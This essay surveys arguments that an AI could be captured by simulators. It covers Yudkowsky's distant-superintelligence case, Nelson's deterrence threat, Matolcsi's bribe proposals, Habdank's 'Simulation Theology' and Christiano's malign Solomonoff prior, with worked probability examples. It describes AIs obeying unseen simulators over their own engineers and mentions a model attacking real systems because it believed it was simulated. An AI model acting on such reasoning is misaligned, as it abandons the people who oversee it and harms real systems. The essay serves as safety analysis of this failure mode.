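It isn't obvious why a distant superintelligence would run the simulations. Our AI in the laboratory acts on its guess about what distant superintelligences do, and a simulation run in another galaxy can't cause that guess to change. A superintelligence that considered only the effects its decision would cause would therefore not spend computing power on simulations. If our AI knew that superintelligences decided this way, it would expect no simulations, and step 4 would fail.

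Yudkowsky therefore assumes that some superintelligences use a logical decision theory. An agent that follows such a theory treats its decision as the output of a procedure and chooses as if it were setting that output everywhere the procedure runs, including inside someone's accurate prediction of what it will do.

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A predictor lets you take one or both of two boxes. The open box contains $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Someone who considers only what their choice can cause takes both, because the money is already in place. An agent with a logical decision theory takes only the closed box, because the predictor made its prediction by working through the same decision procedure the agent is now using. With these amounts, taking only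 the closed box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

In *Notes on can you control the past*, Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who developed one of these theories with Yudkowsky, explains the idea by separating a person from the procedure they use to decide. A predictor in the past had no access to the whole person, including the wind on their face and their particular train of thought, but it could easily have worked out what answer their procedure gives to a simple problem.

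In Yudkowsky's argument, the superintelligence takes the place of the person choosing a box, and our AI takes the place of the predictor. If our AI is good at working out what distant superintelligences do, it will expect simulations from one that decides to run them, even though no signal passes between the two.

The harm comes from the AI's own model of the distant superintelligence. If the AI never thought about distant superintelligences, even a million simulations would not influence it. If it reasoned about them badly, it might serve a superintelligence that ran no simulations or didn't exist. A superintelligence would prefer to have our AI expect the simulations without spending the resources to run them, but an AI that predicted its behavior accurately would know it was bluffing.

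Logical decision theories have had little success in academic philosophy. *On Functional Decision Theory* contains a philosopher's referee report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. The referee thinks their account is wrong, and the journal rejected the paper.

Even if a theory of this kind is the correct account of rational choice, distant superintelligences may not use it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that an agent can do well by the standard of such a theory without acquiring more material resources, so competition need not favour it. In a comment on the same post, Anthony DiGiovanni considers agents that keep their promises because others can see them commit. These agents gain from visible commitments, but that doesn't make them act the same way when nobody can see. He expects following a logical decision theory to lose out where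 it uses up resources and brings nothing back. Simulating AIs to influence an unreachable galaxy seems to be such a case.

But Step 2 needs only some superintelligences to reason this way, and there may be a great many of them. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) lists several ways for very powerful beings to exist beyond our reach. For example, if space is flat, looks much the same everywhere and doesn't loop back on itself, it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Our AI would still have to estimate what share of them use a logical decision theory, care about our region and would devote any resources to it. A probability as high as 0.999 depends on these numbers, which Yudkowsky's argument doesn't supply.

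### From Nelson's threat to Christiano's attack

Rolf Nelson proposed an early version, with humans running the simulation, in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. He imagined a rogue AI about to turn the Earth into computers so that it can calculate some number, C, to 400 decimal places. Years before anyone builds it, Nelson publicly promises that if humanity ends up with a friendly AI instead, he will ask that AI to simulate the rogue one up to the moment of its decision. He will let the simulated AI finish calculating C if it reforms and does so harmlessly, but will switch it off before it finishes if it attacks humanity. A real rogue AI that has read the internet knows about the promise and can't be sure whether it is real or simulated.

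In a second version, Nelson promised to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then to act as if he had made that one. This way, he did not have to outwit a superintelligence in advance.

The rogue AI's obvious countermove is to make itself unable to understand the threat before it looks at the world. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Rolf Nelson how to deter a rogue AI* works out when this would help the AI. Let P_b be the AI's chance of finishing C if it destroys humanity, P_g its chance if it doesn't, and P_n its probability that it is not in a simulation. An AI that ignores the threat succeeds only outside the simulation, so its overall chance is P_b × P_n, and it does better by ignoring the threat only if this is greater than P_g. If P_n is 0.001, the AI should give in unless its chance of finishing C peacefully is below one in a thousand. This assumes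 that Nelson would punish an AI that had made itself unable to understand the threat, which he would have little reason to do if he could see that it had done so.

On the page of his blog headed *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson listed other ways his method could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations, or its makers might have built in the assumption that it isn't in one. Its goal might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. Nelson counted these as failures, but they would protect designers who fear a distant superintelligence. He thought his method had a small but not negligible chance of working.

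The threat in Nelson's scenario changes how the rogue AI behaves, but the AI still wants C. Christiano saw that somebody else could use a similar method as an attack. If an AI's goal refers to the causes of its inputs, a distant superintelligence can change whom the AI serves without reward or punishment, by changing what the AI believes is causing those inputs. Yudkowsky at first called this "Christiano's Hack", and credited Nelson with a less general form of it.

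### How much the simulators have to offer

The earlier example shows the difference between the two methods. In it, an AI that used SIA assigned a probability of 0.999 to being one of a million simulated copies and 0.001 to being in the laboratory. Suppose the AI can either stay loyal to its engineers or obey the simulators. Let the whole real future, meaning everything the laboratory AI might eventually control, have a value of 1. These numbers are illustrative.

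Suppose an AI with a fixed set of human values is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation rather than the laboratory. If it is in the laboratory, staying loyal to humans keeps the future for them, and obeying the simulators loses it. If it is in a simulation, the simulators will reward obedience by spending resources worth a millionth of the real future on things humans value, and loyalty will gain nothing. If the real future is worth 1, loyalty has an expected value of 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, and obedience has 0.999 × 0.000001 = 0.000000999. The AI therefore refuses the offer, although it will almost certainly get nothing for refusing.

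Now replace the fixed values with a pointer, and suppose that the simulators are its referent in the simulated worlds. The result depends on how the designers compare the wishes of one referent with those of another:

| AI's goal | Expected value of loyalty | Expected value of obedience | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human values, offered a millionth of the real future | 0.001 | 0.000000999 | Stays loyal |
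| Pointer, with each referent's values scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | Obeys |
| Pointer, with stakes compared across worlds and a millionth at stake in the simulation | 0.001 | 0.000000999 | Stays loyal |
| The same, with a five-hundredth at stake | 0.001 | 0.001998 | Obeys |

If each referent's values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the simulators don't have to offer anything, because whatever they want most from the AI has a value of 1, even if it is trivial. An AI that instead compares stakes across worlds resists the simulators unless more than about a thousandth of a real future depends on its choice inside the simulation. The rescaling that earlier protected the engineers from outsiders with extreme wishes now removes the engineers' main advantage, which is that far more depends on the laboratory AI than on any simulated one.

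Offering each of the million copies a thousandth of a real future takes about a thousand real futures in total. Running more copies doesn't reduce this total, because doubling their number only halves the offer each one needs. Bribing an AI with fixed values would therefore take a very large amount of resources, as long as the AI could tell a genuine offer from a bluff.

A pointer gives less protection, even when the AI compares stakes. The simulators could commit to destroying some of their own resources if the AI disobeys. The AI would count this as a loss because, if it is in their simulation, it cares about what they value. The simulators would still have to own about a thousand real futures' worth of resources, but they would keep all of them if the AI obeyed.

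In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi tells a story about the same mistake. A human government asks an Oracle, an AI that only makes predictions, whether its president will be happier in ten years if the humans fight some aliens or give in to them. The humans would easily win a war. But the Oracle reasons that short simulations of an Oracle facing a momentous question take little compute and are therefore common. It also thinks that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens', so they will show it a satisfied president if it recommends giving in. It therefore predicts that the president will be happier if the humans give in, and they give up territory.

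Matolcsi thinks the government's biggest mistake was asking for a probability. The humans should have weighted each possibility by what was at stake, because huge regions of space depend on the answer if the Oracle is real, and almost nothing does if it is in a short simulation. He follows this rule himself, making decisions mostly as if he weren't in a simulation, even though he often thinks he probably is.

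Matolcsi mentions a weakness of weighing stakes in a footnote. The simulators' universe might be so much larger than ours that a tiny share of it would be worth more than our entire future. An AI that compared stakes would then be vulnerable to anyone who owned enough, or whom it believed to own enough. The designers would also need a way to weigh the wishes of beings who have nothing in common against each other. A participant in the LessWrong discussion compares this with bargaining theory, where two parties who reach a deal behave as if they were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, and the bargaining determines the weight. Designers and simulators who never meet have no bargain to determine it.

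Nelson's rogue AI, by contrast, has fixed values but is still easy to influence. It wants one calculation finished, and finishing it in a simulation counts as much as finishing it elsewhere. Obeying the simulators is then worth 0.999 and sticking to its own plan at most 0.001, as with the rescaled pointer. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible is harder to satisfy, because it may not count simulated paperclips, and even if the simulators offer real ones, a few would hardly matter to it.

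### Humans as the distant party

Bostrom used the name "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the idea that an AI might change its behaviour because it suspects it is in a simulation. Some alignment researchers hope to use this to restrain an AI that has already escaped human control. If this method works for them, it might also work for a distant superintelligence, so their arguments about whether humans would have the resources for it and could aim it at the right AI are also relevant to step 3.

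*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) makes the most detailed proposal. In its scenario, humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, settles a large part of the universe, and then runs many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are realistic enough to fool a young AI that has just taken over. If a simulated AI leaves the humans on Earth in peace, and changes its own code so that it will do so for at least a billion years, it gets ten real planets. If it harms them, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before changing its code, it gets at most a server to run on.

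An AI that wants paperclips would lose one planet by sparing the humans if it is in the real world, and gain ten if it is in a simulation. It should therefore spare them if it assigns a probability above 1/11 to being in a simulation. It could still conquer the rest of the universe.

Soares argued against such hopes in 2022, warning that agents with logical decision theories aren't generally kind to each other. They cooperate when it gets them more of what they want, and an AI that wants paperclips will use humans as raw material unless sparing them leads to more paperclips. He also argued that people can't obtain half the universe by promising simulated AIs less than half of it. Matolcsi agrees, and asks for only one planet. As with the million copies, the total reward has to cover what the real AI gives up, however the simulators divide it. Humans can offer enough in exchange for one planet,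 but a superintelligence that wants an AI with fixed values to hand over everything must be ready to give up at least as much as it gains.

If the AI spares the Earth, it may lose more than the planet itself. Turning the whole Earth into a factory might be the quickest way to start an interstellar industry, and any delay lets some galaxies move permanently out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that a year's delay loses about three galaxies. Matolcsi replies that this is a tiny fraction of the reachable universe. Even allowing for aliens expanding towards us, he puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million for each year of delay, and he thinks enough people would accept that loss to protect their friends and families.

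Soares doubted that a successful civilisation would save doomed humans elsewhere, because he suspected it would get more value from using its resources at home. Matolcsi pointed out that not everyone has to agree to a rescue, and that he intends to use his own share of resources for one. A distant superintelligence would face a similar choice between using its resources for itself and using them to influence places it will never see. The cost premise therefore holds best against an AI with a rescaled pointer, because the attacker then needs resources only for computing.

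### Singling out one civilisation

The sharper disagreement was about whether the survivors could aim at the right AI. Soares considered this using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history constantly splits into branches. If success required 75 more coincidences, each with even odds, the branches where humanity succeeded would have about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total weight. Even if those survivors offered everything they had, they would struggle to get the losers a single star in return. Matolcsi replied that the successful civilisation doesn't have to be a near-copy of ours that branched off recently. It could have diverged 200 years ago, or just be similar enough to think of the same plan.

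Soares objected that such survivors wouldn't know which AIs had taken over elsewhere. They could easily invent a plausible AI, but far more AIs are plausible than physics really produces. He compared this to a gas that was once compressed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. It is easy to draw a plausible arrangement of the particles today, but vastly harder to draw one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Most of the survivors' resources would therefore go to AIs that never existed, or to things that no real AI wanted.

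Matolcsi answered that the simulated AI doesn't have to match the real one. Suppose there are two AIs, one real and one simulated by aliens. One wants paperclips, the other wants corkscrews, and neither can tell whether it is simulated. If each knows that the simulated AI will get ten planets for giving up one, both should give up a planet, even though the aliens never guessed what the real AI was like. He also calculated that if half of all civilisations align their AI, and each of these runs two simulations of an AI taking over, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. A young AI that knew only this should assign a probability of 2/3 to being simulated.

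A small invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that 1,024 histories look equally plausible to a young AI. Physics produces only one of them, and simulators elsewhere pick two from the list at random and run them. An AI that can't work out which history physics produces knows only that there are two simulated AIs and one real one. The details it observes are equally likely for each of the three, so it should think it is simulated with a probability of 2/3. An AI that could work out that physics produces its own history would know that there is a real AI with its evidence. The chance that a simulation also matches that evidence is only about 2 in 1,024, so it would put its probability of being simulated at about 0.2%.

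So Matolcsi is right if the AI can't do the calculation, and Soares is right if it can. Soares accepted that no early AI could simulate the universe to check. He thought it should still adopt the simplest explanation, that its past is as real and orderly as it looks, but he admitted that nobody has a good theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason about this. They didn't agree, and each offered to bet $100 on the verdict of outside judges.

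An attacker would want to reach the AI before it can learn enough to see through a simulation. For the same reason, Matolcsi's rules require the AI to change its code before it becomes much smarter. An AI with a pointer is also easier to target than one with fixed values. To bribe an AI with fixed values, the simulators must find out what it wants, and Soares expected them to waste most of their offers on wrong guesses. An AI with a pointer takes its values from whoever it believes it serves, so the simulators need only know that its goal contains a pointer and have a convincing candidate for the referent.

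### Rival simulators

Yudkowsky considers one superintelligence at a time, but if one would gain from simulating our AI, others would too. Matolcsi admits that an AI might think of so many possible simulators with different aims that it gives up trying to please any of them. He thinks this is unlikely, because successful descendants of humanity have an unusually good reason to simulate Earth at this point in its history.

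Rivals cancel each other out only on questions where they disagree. Suppose the AI has a rescaled pointer and its 0.999 is divided equally between two simulators. If one wants the AI to build a certain machine and the other doesn't, their wishes balance, and the engineers decide the matter with their 0.001. But both simulators may want the AI to stop taking orders from the engineers, in which case their combined 0.999 outweighs the engineers' 0.001.

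Matolcsi describes a demand that all the simulators could share. Each would want a civilisation such as ours to hand power to an AI that works out what possible simulators want, and in what proportions, and serves that mixture. The engineers would lose control of our AI even though no single superintelligence had captured it. Bostrom suggests that distant powers might also coordinate without contact, if each predicts the others' choices and adjusts its own. He leaves open whether they would form a single bloc or remain in conflict.

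Bostrom thinks that if the powers that dominate the cosmos share norms, we may have moral as well as prudential reasons to build AI that respects them, much as a guest follows the rules of the house. On that view, an AI that gives weight to distant powers might be behaving well. The engineers could accept this and still object to losing control through the AI's pointer to the people it serves, because an AI captured this way serves whoever seems to be running the most simulations, whatever that party's norms are.

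The AI could also become a simulator, which Nelson listed among the ways his plan might fail. Matolcsi considers an AI that wants only to survive. Such an AI could conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and reward all the copies for having attacked. A young AI that expected this would have a reason to attack. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about this case. The case resembles the race between Dr. Evil and the Philosophy Defense Force.

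### Telling the AI which simulator to believe in

Rivals would matter less if the AI already had a firm belief about who was simulating it, and some authors have tried to give it one. Matolcsi wrote his proposal partly so that a future AI would read it and conclude that such simulations are likely. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the AI directly and argues that the AI is probably in a simulation with an unknown number of levels, built to test whether it is kind to humans.

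Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, would instead train the belief into the model. His "Simulation Theology" teaches that a single, all-knowing optimizer runs our world to train humans for work in its own. An AI that kills or enslaves people, or gives them all the same comfortable life, spoils the training. The optimizer may then intervene, or end the simulation and the AI with it. The AI can't take the humans' place, because only human lives contribute to the training. The theology keeps the optimizer's exact aims unknown so that the AI won't try to satisfy them by a shortcut.

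Habdank takes the idea from research on religion. He cites work suggesting that people with psychopathic traits behave better if they believe in a watcher they can't deceive, though he warns against extrapolating too freely from humans to machines. He calls his proposal a hypothesis and sets out four stages of testing, from fine-tuning an existing model to adding the doctrine to pre-training text. He reports no results from any of them. He concedes that a model might only pretend to believe, and that a superintelligent one might reject the doctrine in favour of a simpler explanation.

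Believing that it is in a simulation can also lead a model to do harm, as Claude Mythos 5's attack on real systems suggests. Habdank's doctrine is meant to prevent this by adding that the simulator cares about the simulated humans, but it works only if the model believes that too.

Under Simulation Theology, the designers themselves would convince the AI that it is in a simulation. For an AI with a pointer, this would complete step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument for the attacker. An AI told to serve "the beings who built this AI" might then decide that the phrase refers to the optimizer, which wants humans to become devoted workers on its projects. If the AI later stopped believing in this optimizer but still believed it was in a simulation, it would have to work out for itself who the simulators were and what they wanted.

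## Simulators as hypotheses in a simplicity-based prior

Yudkowsky's argument requires a distant superintelligence that decides to run simulations and an AI that counts the copies. An AI could also come to believe in simulators because its prior favours simple hypotheses about its environment. If the simplest explanation of its evidence contains simulators, it will conclude, without counting copies, that it is probably simulated. Christiano argued in 2016 that this could happen under the universal prior, the best-known formal rule for favouring simple hypotheses.

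### Weighting programs by their length

Ray Solomonoff introduced the universal prior in the 1960s. It represents all evidence as a string of 0s and 1s, and treats every computer program that could print the string as a hypothesis about where the string came from. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the usual formula for the prior probability of a string x:

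M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

Suppose the evidence so far is 01010101 and there are only three programs, with invented lengths:

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 for ever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0101010101… |
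| Print 01 four times, then 1s for ever | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 0101010111… |
| Print 10 for ever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1010101010… |

The evidence so far rules out the third program and favours neither of the other two, so their relative weights depend only on their lengths. The first has eight times the weight of the second, so the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9. If a 0 appears, it rules out the second program.

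*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states the standard result that this method's predictions become accurate after enough observations, provided that a computable process produces the data. To see why, suppose an 800-bit program prints the true data. M then gives those data a probability of at least 2^(−800), however long the string gets. If we give each prediction a penalty of one bit when M gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits when it gave 1/4, and so on, the total penalty never exceeds 800 bits.

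The universal prior M depends on the choice of machine, because a program's length depends on the machine it is written for. No computer can calculate M exactly, either. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) considers the usual replies, that the choice of machine matters less as data come in and that computers can approximate M. But these approximations don't always converge with one another, so someone who relies on them may no longer be able to claim that more data makes the choice of machine matter less.

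### Finding the camera

Suppose an AI's evidence comes from a camera. A program that calculates the whole history of the universe also needs a bridge rule to output what the camera records. A bridge rule is the part of a hypothesis that identifies which features of the described world are the AI's observations. It has to specify where the camera is, when the recording starts, how to follow the camera as the Earth moves, and which electrical states count as 0 and 1.

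Specifying all of this takes bits. Picking one thing out of N equally likely things takes log₂ N bits. The Earth contains about 10^51 electrons, so picking out one of them takes about 169 bits, in addition to the bits needed to locate the Earth. A keyboard is no easier to locate than a camera. Landmarks take fewer bits because they have short descriptions, such as "the hottest place in the universe", but the camera is unlikely to be at one.

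A program could avoid the search by simulating only the room with the camera in it. But it would then have to describe everything in the room, and a furnished room is probably much harder to describe than the early universe. Charlie Steiner tried to estimate these lengths in 2022, starting from the roughly 10^16 bits that a person who lives to 80 takes in through the senses. A program that listed the state of every electron on Earth would be far longer than the sensory data it was supposed to explain.

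The intended hypothesis, which includes our universe and our camera, therefore probably consists of a short description of the laws of physics and a fairly long bridge rule.

### Christiano's argument

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains how a shorter program might take a roundabout route. Xu invents a programming language that ignores every letter unless it appears ten times in a row. The quickest way to write almost anything in this language is to spell out, ten letters at a time, the single command that runs ordinary Python code, and then to write the rest in ordinary Python. Similarly, the shortest program that prints our camera's data might run somebody else's universe. Christiano's argument, with Xu's details, is this:

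1. A very short program can specify a universe that eventually contains intelligent agents.
2. Some of these agents spread through their universe and discover how simple its laws are. They realise that a short program produces their universe, and that it therefore has a lot of weight in the universal prior.
3. Some of them want to influence other universes, where people use this prior to make important decisions.
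4. They work out which places in their own universe the shortest bridge rules would read, and take control of those places.
5. There they write the data that an important predictor in another universe has received, which they find out by simulating that universe.
6. The program for their universe, with its short bridge rule, now matches the predictor's evidence. If it is shorter than the intended program, it gets most of the weight.
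7. When the predictor faces an important decision, the agents write whatever will lead to the decision they want.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of the kind of predictor simulators would look for. People put someone in a sealed room to think for a year, and ask a machine that uses the universal prior to predict what the person will write at the end. If they act on the prediction immediately, whoever controls the prediction can determine what they do.

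Xu supports the first step with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers have competed to write its rules in as little code as possible, and the shortest version Xu found takes 6 bytes. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Nobody has shown that a pattern this small would produce intelligent life, and Xu says he is not an expert, so he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

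A program that predicts correctly for years and then gives false predictions need not be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. In the toy example it was longer, because the program that switched to 1s needed three extra bits for the instruction to switch. But the agents' program contains no such instruction. The agents decide for themselves when to lie, and they exist because of the laws of their universe, which are already counted in the program's length.

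The agents can save further bits because they choose their targets. A program that describes our camera directly has to pick it out from every other possible data source in the universe. The agents ignore decisions that don't matter and universes where nobody uses a version of the prior that favours them. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those universes and decisions would save the agents 30 to 40 bits.

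### Comparing the two programs

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on decision theory, set out the comparison in a reply to Cole Wyeth, who quotes it in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). Dai supposes that our universe and the agents' universe have the same laws but different starting conditions. Each program then consists of the laws, the starting conditions, and the location of the data, and only the last two can differ. The agents' history and technology add no bits, because they follow from the laws and the starting conditions.

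With invented lengths, the comparison might look like this:

| Part | Intended program | Malign program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Starting conditions | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Location of the data | 300 bits | 280 bits |
| Total | 800 bits | 780 bits |

The malign program is 20 bits shorter, so its weight is 2^20 (about a million) times greater. If these are the only two programs that fit the evidence, the AI gives the malign one a probability of about 0.999999.

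A saving of 20 bits is only 2.5% of the total. If locating the data in the agents' universe took 320 bits instead of 280, the AI would give the malign hypothesis a probability of less than one in a million. The calculation shows that small differences in length could greatly change the probabilities, but nobody knows any of these lengths to within a few per cent, so it can't establish which program would be shorter.

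Dai adds that the agents could run a trillion simulations of our planet, each with roughly the same weight as the original. Together they would have as much weight as a single program 40 bits shorter. This assumes that each simulation is as easy to locate as the real planet. If a bridge rule has to pick one simulation out of a trillion equally ordinary ones, it needs about 40 extra bits, which cancels the advantage. The agents would do better to put one simulation somewhere that is easy to describe.

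### What this does to a pointer

If an AI only makes predictions, the damage is limited. The agents gain nothing until they write something false. If the AI isn't really in their simulation, the camera then records something else, and the malign hypothesis loses all its weight. In the example, the AI loses 20 bits each time something happens that it had given a probability of one in a million. It can lose at most 800 bits in total, so it can make at most 40 such errors. One might still be enough to do the damage, as in the case of the person in the sealed room. The limit also assumes that a computable process produces the data, which may not hold if the predictor is uncomputable and the world reacts to its predictions.

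If the AI's goal uses a pointer, such as "serve the beings who built this AI", the agents don't have to lie. Those beings are the engineers under the intended hypothesis, but may be the agents who run the simulation under the malign one. A pointer that identifies people by channel picks out the agents even more clearly, since they write the data. Both programs can print the same bits forever, so no observation will change the million-to-one odds. An AI with a rescaled pointer will then do what it thinks the agents want, even though all its predictions are correct.

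The universal prior rates programs by their output, and two programs with the same output can contain different builders. This would be harmless if all the short programs contained the same builders, but Solomonoff's method doesn't guarantee that. Programs also don't identify which part of their calculation is a builder, so the AI needs a further procedure to find one. Kosoy's PreDCA is an attempt at such a procedure.

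### Could the agents hit their target?

By early 2026, LessWrong's index page *Malign Prior Arguments* listed ten posts on this subject, the oldest from 2018 and the newest by Wyeth. Many of the objections concern the fourth and fifth steps.

The agents cannot observe which part of their universe a bridge rule reads. For every program that prints a 1 when a certain cell is alive, there is an equally long one that prints a 0 instead. So it is hard to see how the agents could send a message, or why they would sacrifice anything in their own world to try.

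Christiano replies that the agents don't need to know. They can write to many places at once, such as the cells that were alive at the start or the sites of the most energetic events in their universe, and most of this would take few of their resources. The intended program faces the same difficulty, because hardly any bridge rules read a particular camera on Earth either. Christiano is confident that many more rules read something the agents could control. This seems right for a universe with a few obvious landmarks. But he has not calculated the two shares of rules for any particular universe, and the agents' guesses add bits that the short estimates for the Game of Life leave out.

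Vlad Mikulik's 2018 clarification separates a modest claim from an ambitious one. The modest claim is that, for *some* strings, a program containing an agent who decides to print the string is shorter than the program that would naturally produce it, so those strings get more probability than they should. Mikulik finds this very plausible because there are so many possible programs and strings. The ambitious claim is that this happens for strings people care about, such as camera data, and that a false continuation could become about as probable as the true one.

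Commenters on his post disagreed about the ambitious claim. One objected that a program with an agent in it must describe both the agent and the string the agent is aiming at, so it must be longer than a program for the string alone. Christiano answered that describing a universe that supports life already produces the agent, and the intended program has to describe such a universe too. The agent then picks a target at random from the important strings. If one string in a quadrillion is important, this saves about 50 bits. The critic replied that if a string is important, there should be a simple reason for it, which the intended program could also use. Christiano didn't think a camera that a robot uses to make decisions is any simpler to describe than other places on Earth.

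Mikulik doubted that the agents would have much reason to spend resources on influencing the universal prior, because no one can run it and so hardly anyone will ever base a decision on it.

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, developed this into a stronger objection in 2024. The agents live inside computer programs, so they can't calculate the universal prior or simulate anybody who uses it. At best they can simulate people who use some computable substitute. But a substitute that is any good in practice will favour programs that run quickly, and the agents' program is extremely slow, because it has to run a whole universe until life evolves and then simulate ours. On this view, the agents can influence the universal prior but can't study its users, and they can study the users of practical substitutes but can't influence those.

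Some replies deny that the agents need an exact simulation. An expert who wants a government to take her advice over that of nine rivals can guess how officials choose whom to trust without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist accepts that idealisations can be useful, but warns that a small error sometimes changes everything. For example, a theory that ignores the thin layer of slow air around an aeroplane wing gets the forces on the wing wrong. An approximation of the prior might go wrong in a similar way when it is made inside a program that is itself inside another approximation. Another participant thought that the scenario was confused, and that the answer depends on how somebody got access to an uncomputable prior.

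Mathematicians can make the scenario precise with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. It answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) applies them to Solomonoff's method. If the agents and the predictor both have such a device, they can reason about each other as equals. Participants in the 2024 discussion disagreed about whether the agents could then send a useful message, because an oracle that has to give consistent answers to people who react to those answers may give them very little information.

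### Does the argument need this prior?

Steiner compared the two kinds of program using what he called wild estimates, and was surprised to find that the simulators had the advantage. He concluded that the universal prior is malign and that this is "not a big deal". If the problem is limited to the universal prior, the second conclusion is easy to accept, because nobody can use that prior.

Matolcsi argues that the general argument for simulators is enough without the universal prior, which he thinks has mostly caused confusion. His Oracle, which advised humans to surrender to aliens, relied only on the premise that simulations of important decisions take few resources to run and are therefore common. As far as he can tell, his argument differs from Christiano's only in that his simulators have a large universe and run many simulations, while Christiano's have a *simple* universe and may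 run just one, in a place that is easy to describe.

On Matolcsi's account, the prior is useful only because the universe may be infinite. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many simulated Oracles and infinitely many real ones, so the Oracle can't work out what share of them are simulated. An AI that uses SIA has the same problem. The Oracle can get an answer by weighting each observer according to the length of the shortest description of that observer's universe and location, since these weights add up to a finite total. Matolcsi finds it natural to give simple universes more weight, but he is much less happy about giving more weight to observers who are easy to locate. A friend of his who accepts the theory once said that humanity must have greatly helped its souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe, because everyone near it became easier to locate.

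Matolcsi's argument works only if the Oracle has a reason to think that the simulations exist. A machine using the universal prior gives weight to the agents' universe because that universe has a short program, whether or not it exists. Showing that nobody is running simulations would therefore defeat only Matolcsi's argument. However, his argument applies to any sufficiently thoughtful AI, so abandoning the universal prior would not be enough to protect one. He doubts that either argument will matter in practice any time soon, because a truthful Oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

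### Is the belief in simulators a mistake?

Conversations at a conference on agent foundations convinced Wyeth that the universal prior can be attacked in this way, and he credits Sam Eisenstat in particular with getting the point across. He used to think it couldn't be, because the prior embodies correct reasoning. If it led a machine to take simulators seriously, then we should too, and nobody would have tricked the machine.

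Wyeth realized that the universal prior doesn't account for the fact that every predictor is part of the world it predicts. Our evidence has to reach us through a sensor attached to a brain or a computer. But the prior gives bridge rules that read such sensors no special weight over rules that read the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, an example Wyeth takes from Kosoy. The intended program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a decision maker's sensor. Agents who want to influence decisions would only simulate decision makers, so their program needs few extra bits to specify this.

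To see how much this matters, suppose that 60 of the table's 300 bits for the camera's location only specify that the data reach a predictor. If the prior had this fact built in, the intended program would need only 740 bits. The malign program would stay at 780 if it already did without those 60 bits. The intended program would then be 40 bits shorter than the malign one instead of 20 bits longer, and the probability of the malign hypothesis would fall from 0.999999 to below one in a trillion.

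So the belief in simulators can be a mistake, because it can result from penalizing the intended hypothesis for the complexity of a fact that every predictor should assume. Physicalist priors, such as the one in PreDCA, aim to remove this penalty. Correcting the mistake wouldn't show that there are no simulators, and an AI could still believe in them for other reasons, such as evidence that somebody runs a great many simulations.

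Wyeth compares the malign-prior argument to an argument for God. Someone who marvels at being a thinking creature rather than a rock might infer that a thinking creator must have wanted them to exist, and then try to work out what else the creator wants. He originally expected Solomonoff's method to reject such reasoning because adding a creator makes the hypothesis more complicated. He now thinks the method gives such reasoning more weight than people should, because it has no prior expectation of finding itself inside a robot.

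He still doubts that the attack would succeed, since so much has to go right for the agents:

- Their universe must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve in it. If the program has to describe intelligence directly, the intended program can use the same description to find our predictor.
- Life probably has to evolve fairly soon, because it may take many bits to specify a very late time.
- The agents must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
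- They need a lot of computing power, and they may have to coordinate with rivals whom they cannot simulate.
- Our universe must be computable, and preferably simple, or the agents will have trouble including it among their simulations.
- The predictor must be able to work out what the agents want, although it can presumably reason about them only roughly.

Xu answers the second difficulty by noting that some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so the agents could wait for the ten-to-the-hundredth tick of their universe's clock, if they can survive that long. The third difficulty seems more serious. Even if one civilisation in a thousand made the attempt, this would add only about 10 bits to the description of the malign hypothesis. But if every civilisation that thought carefully about the plan saw that it was confused, none would attempt it.

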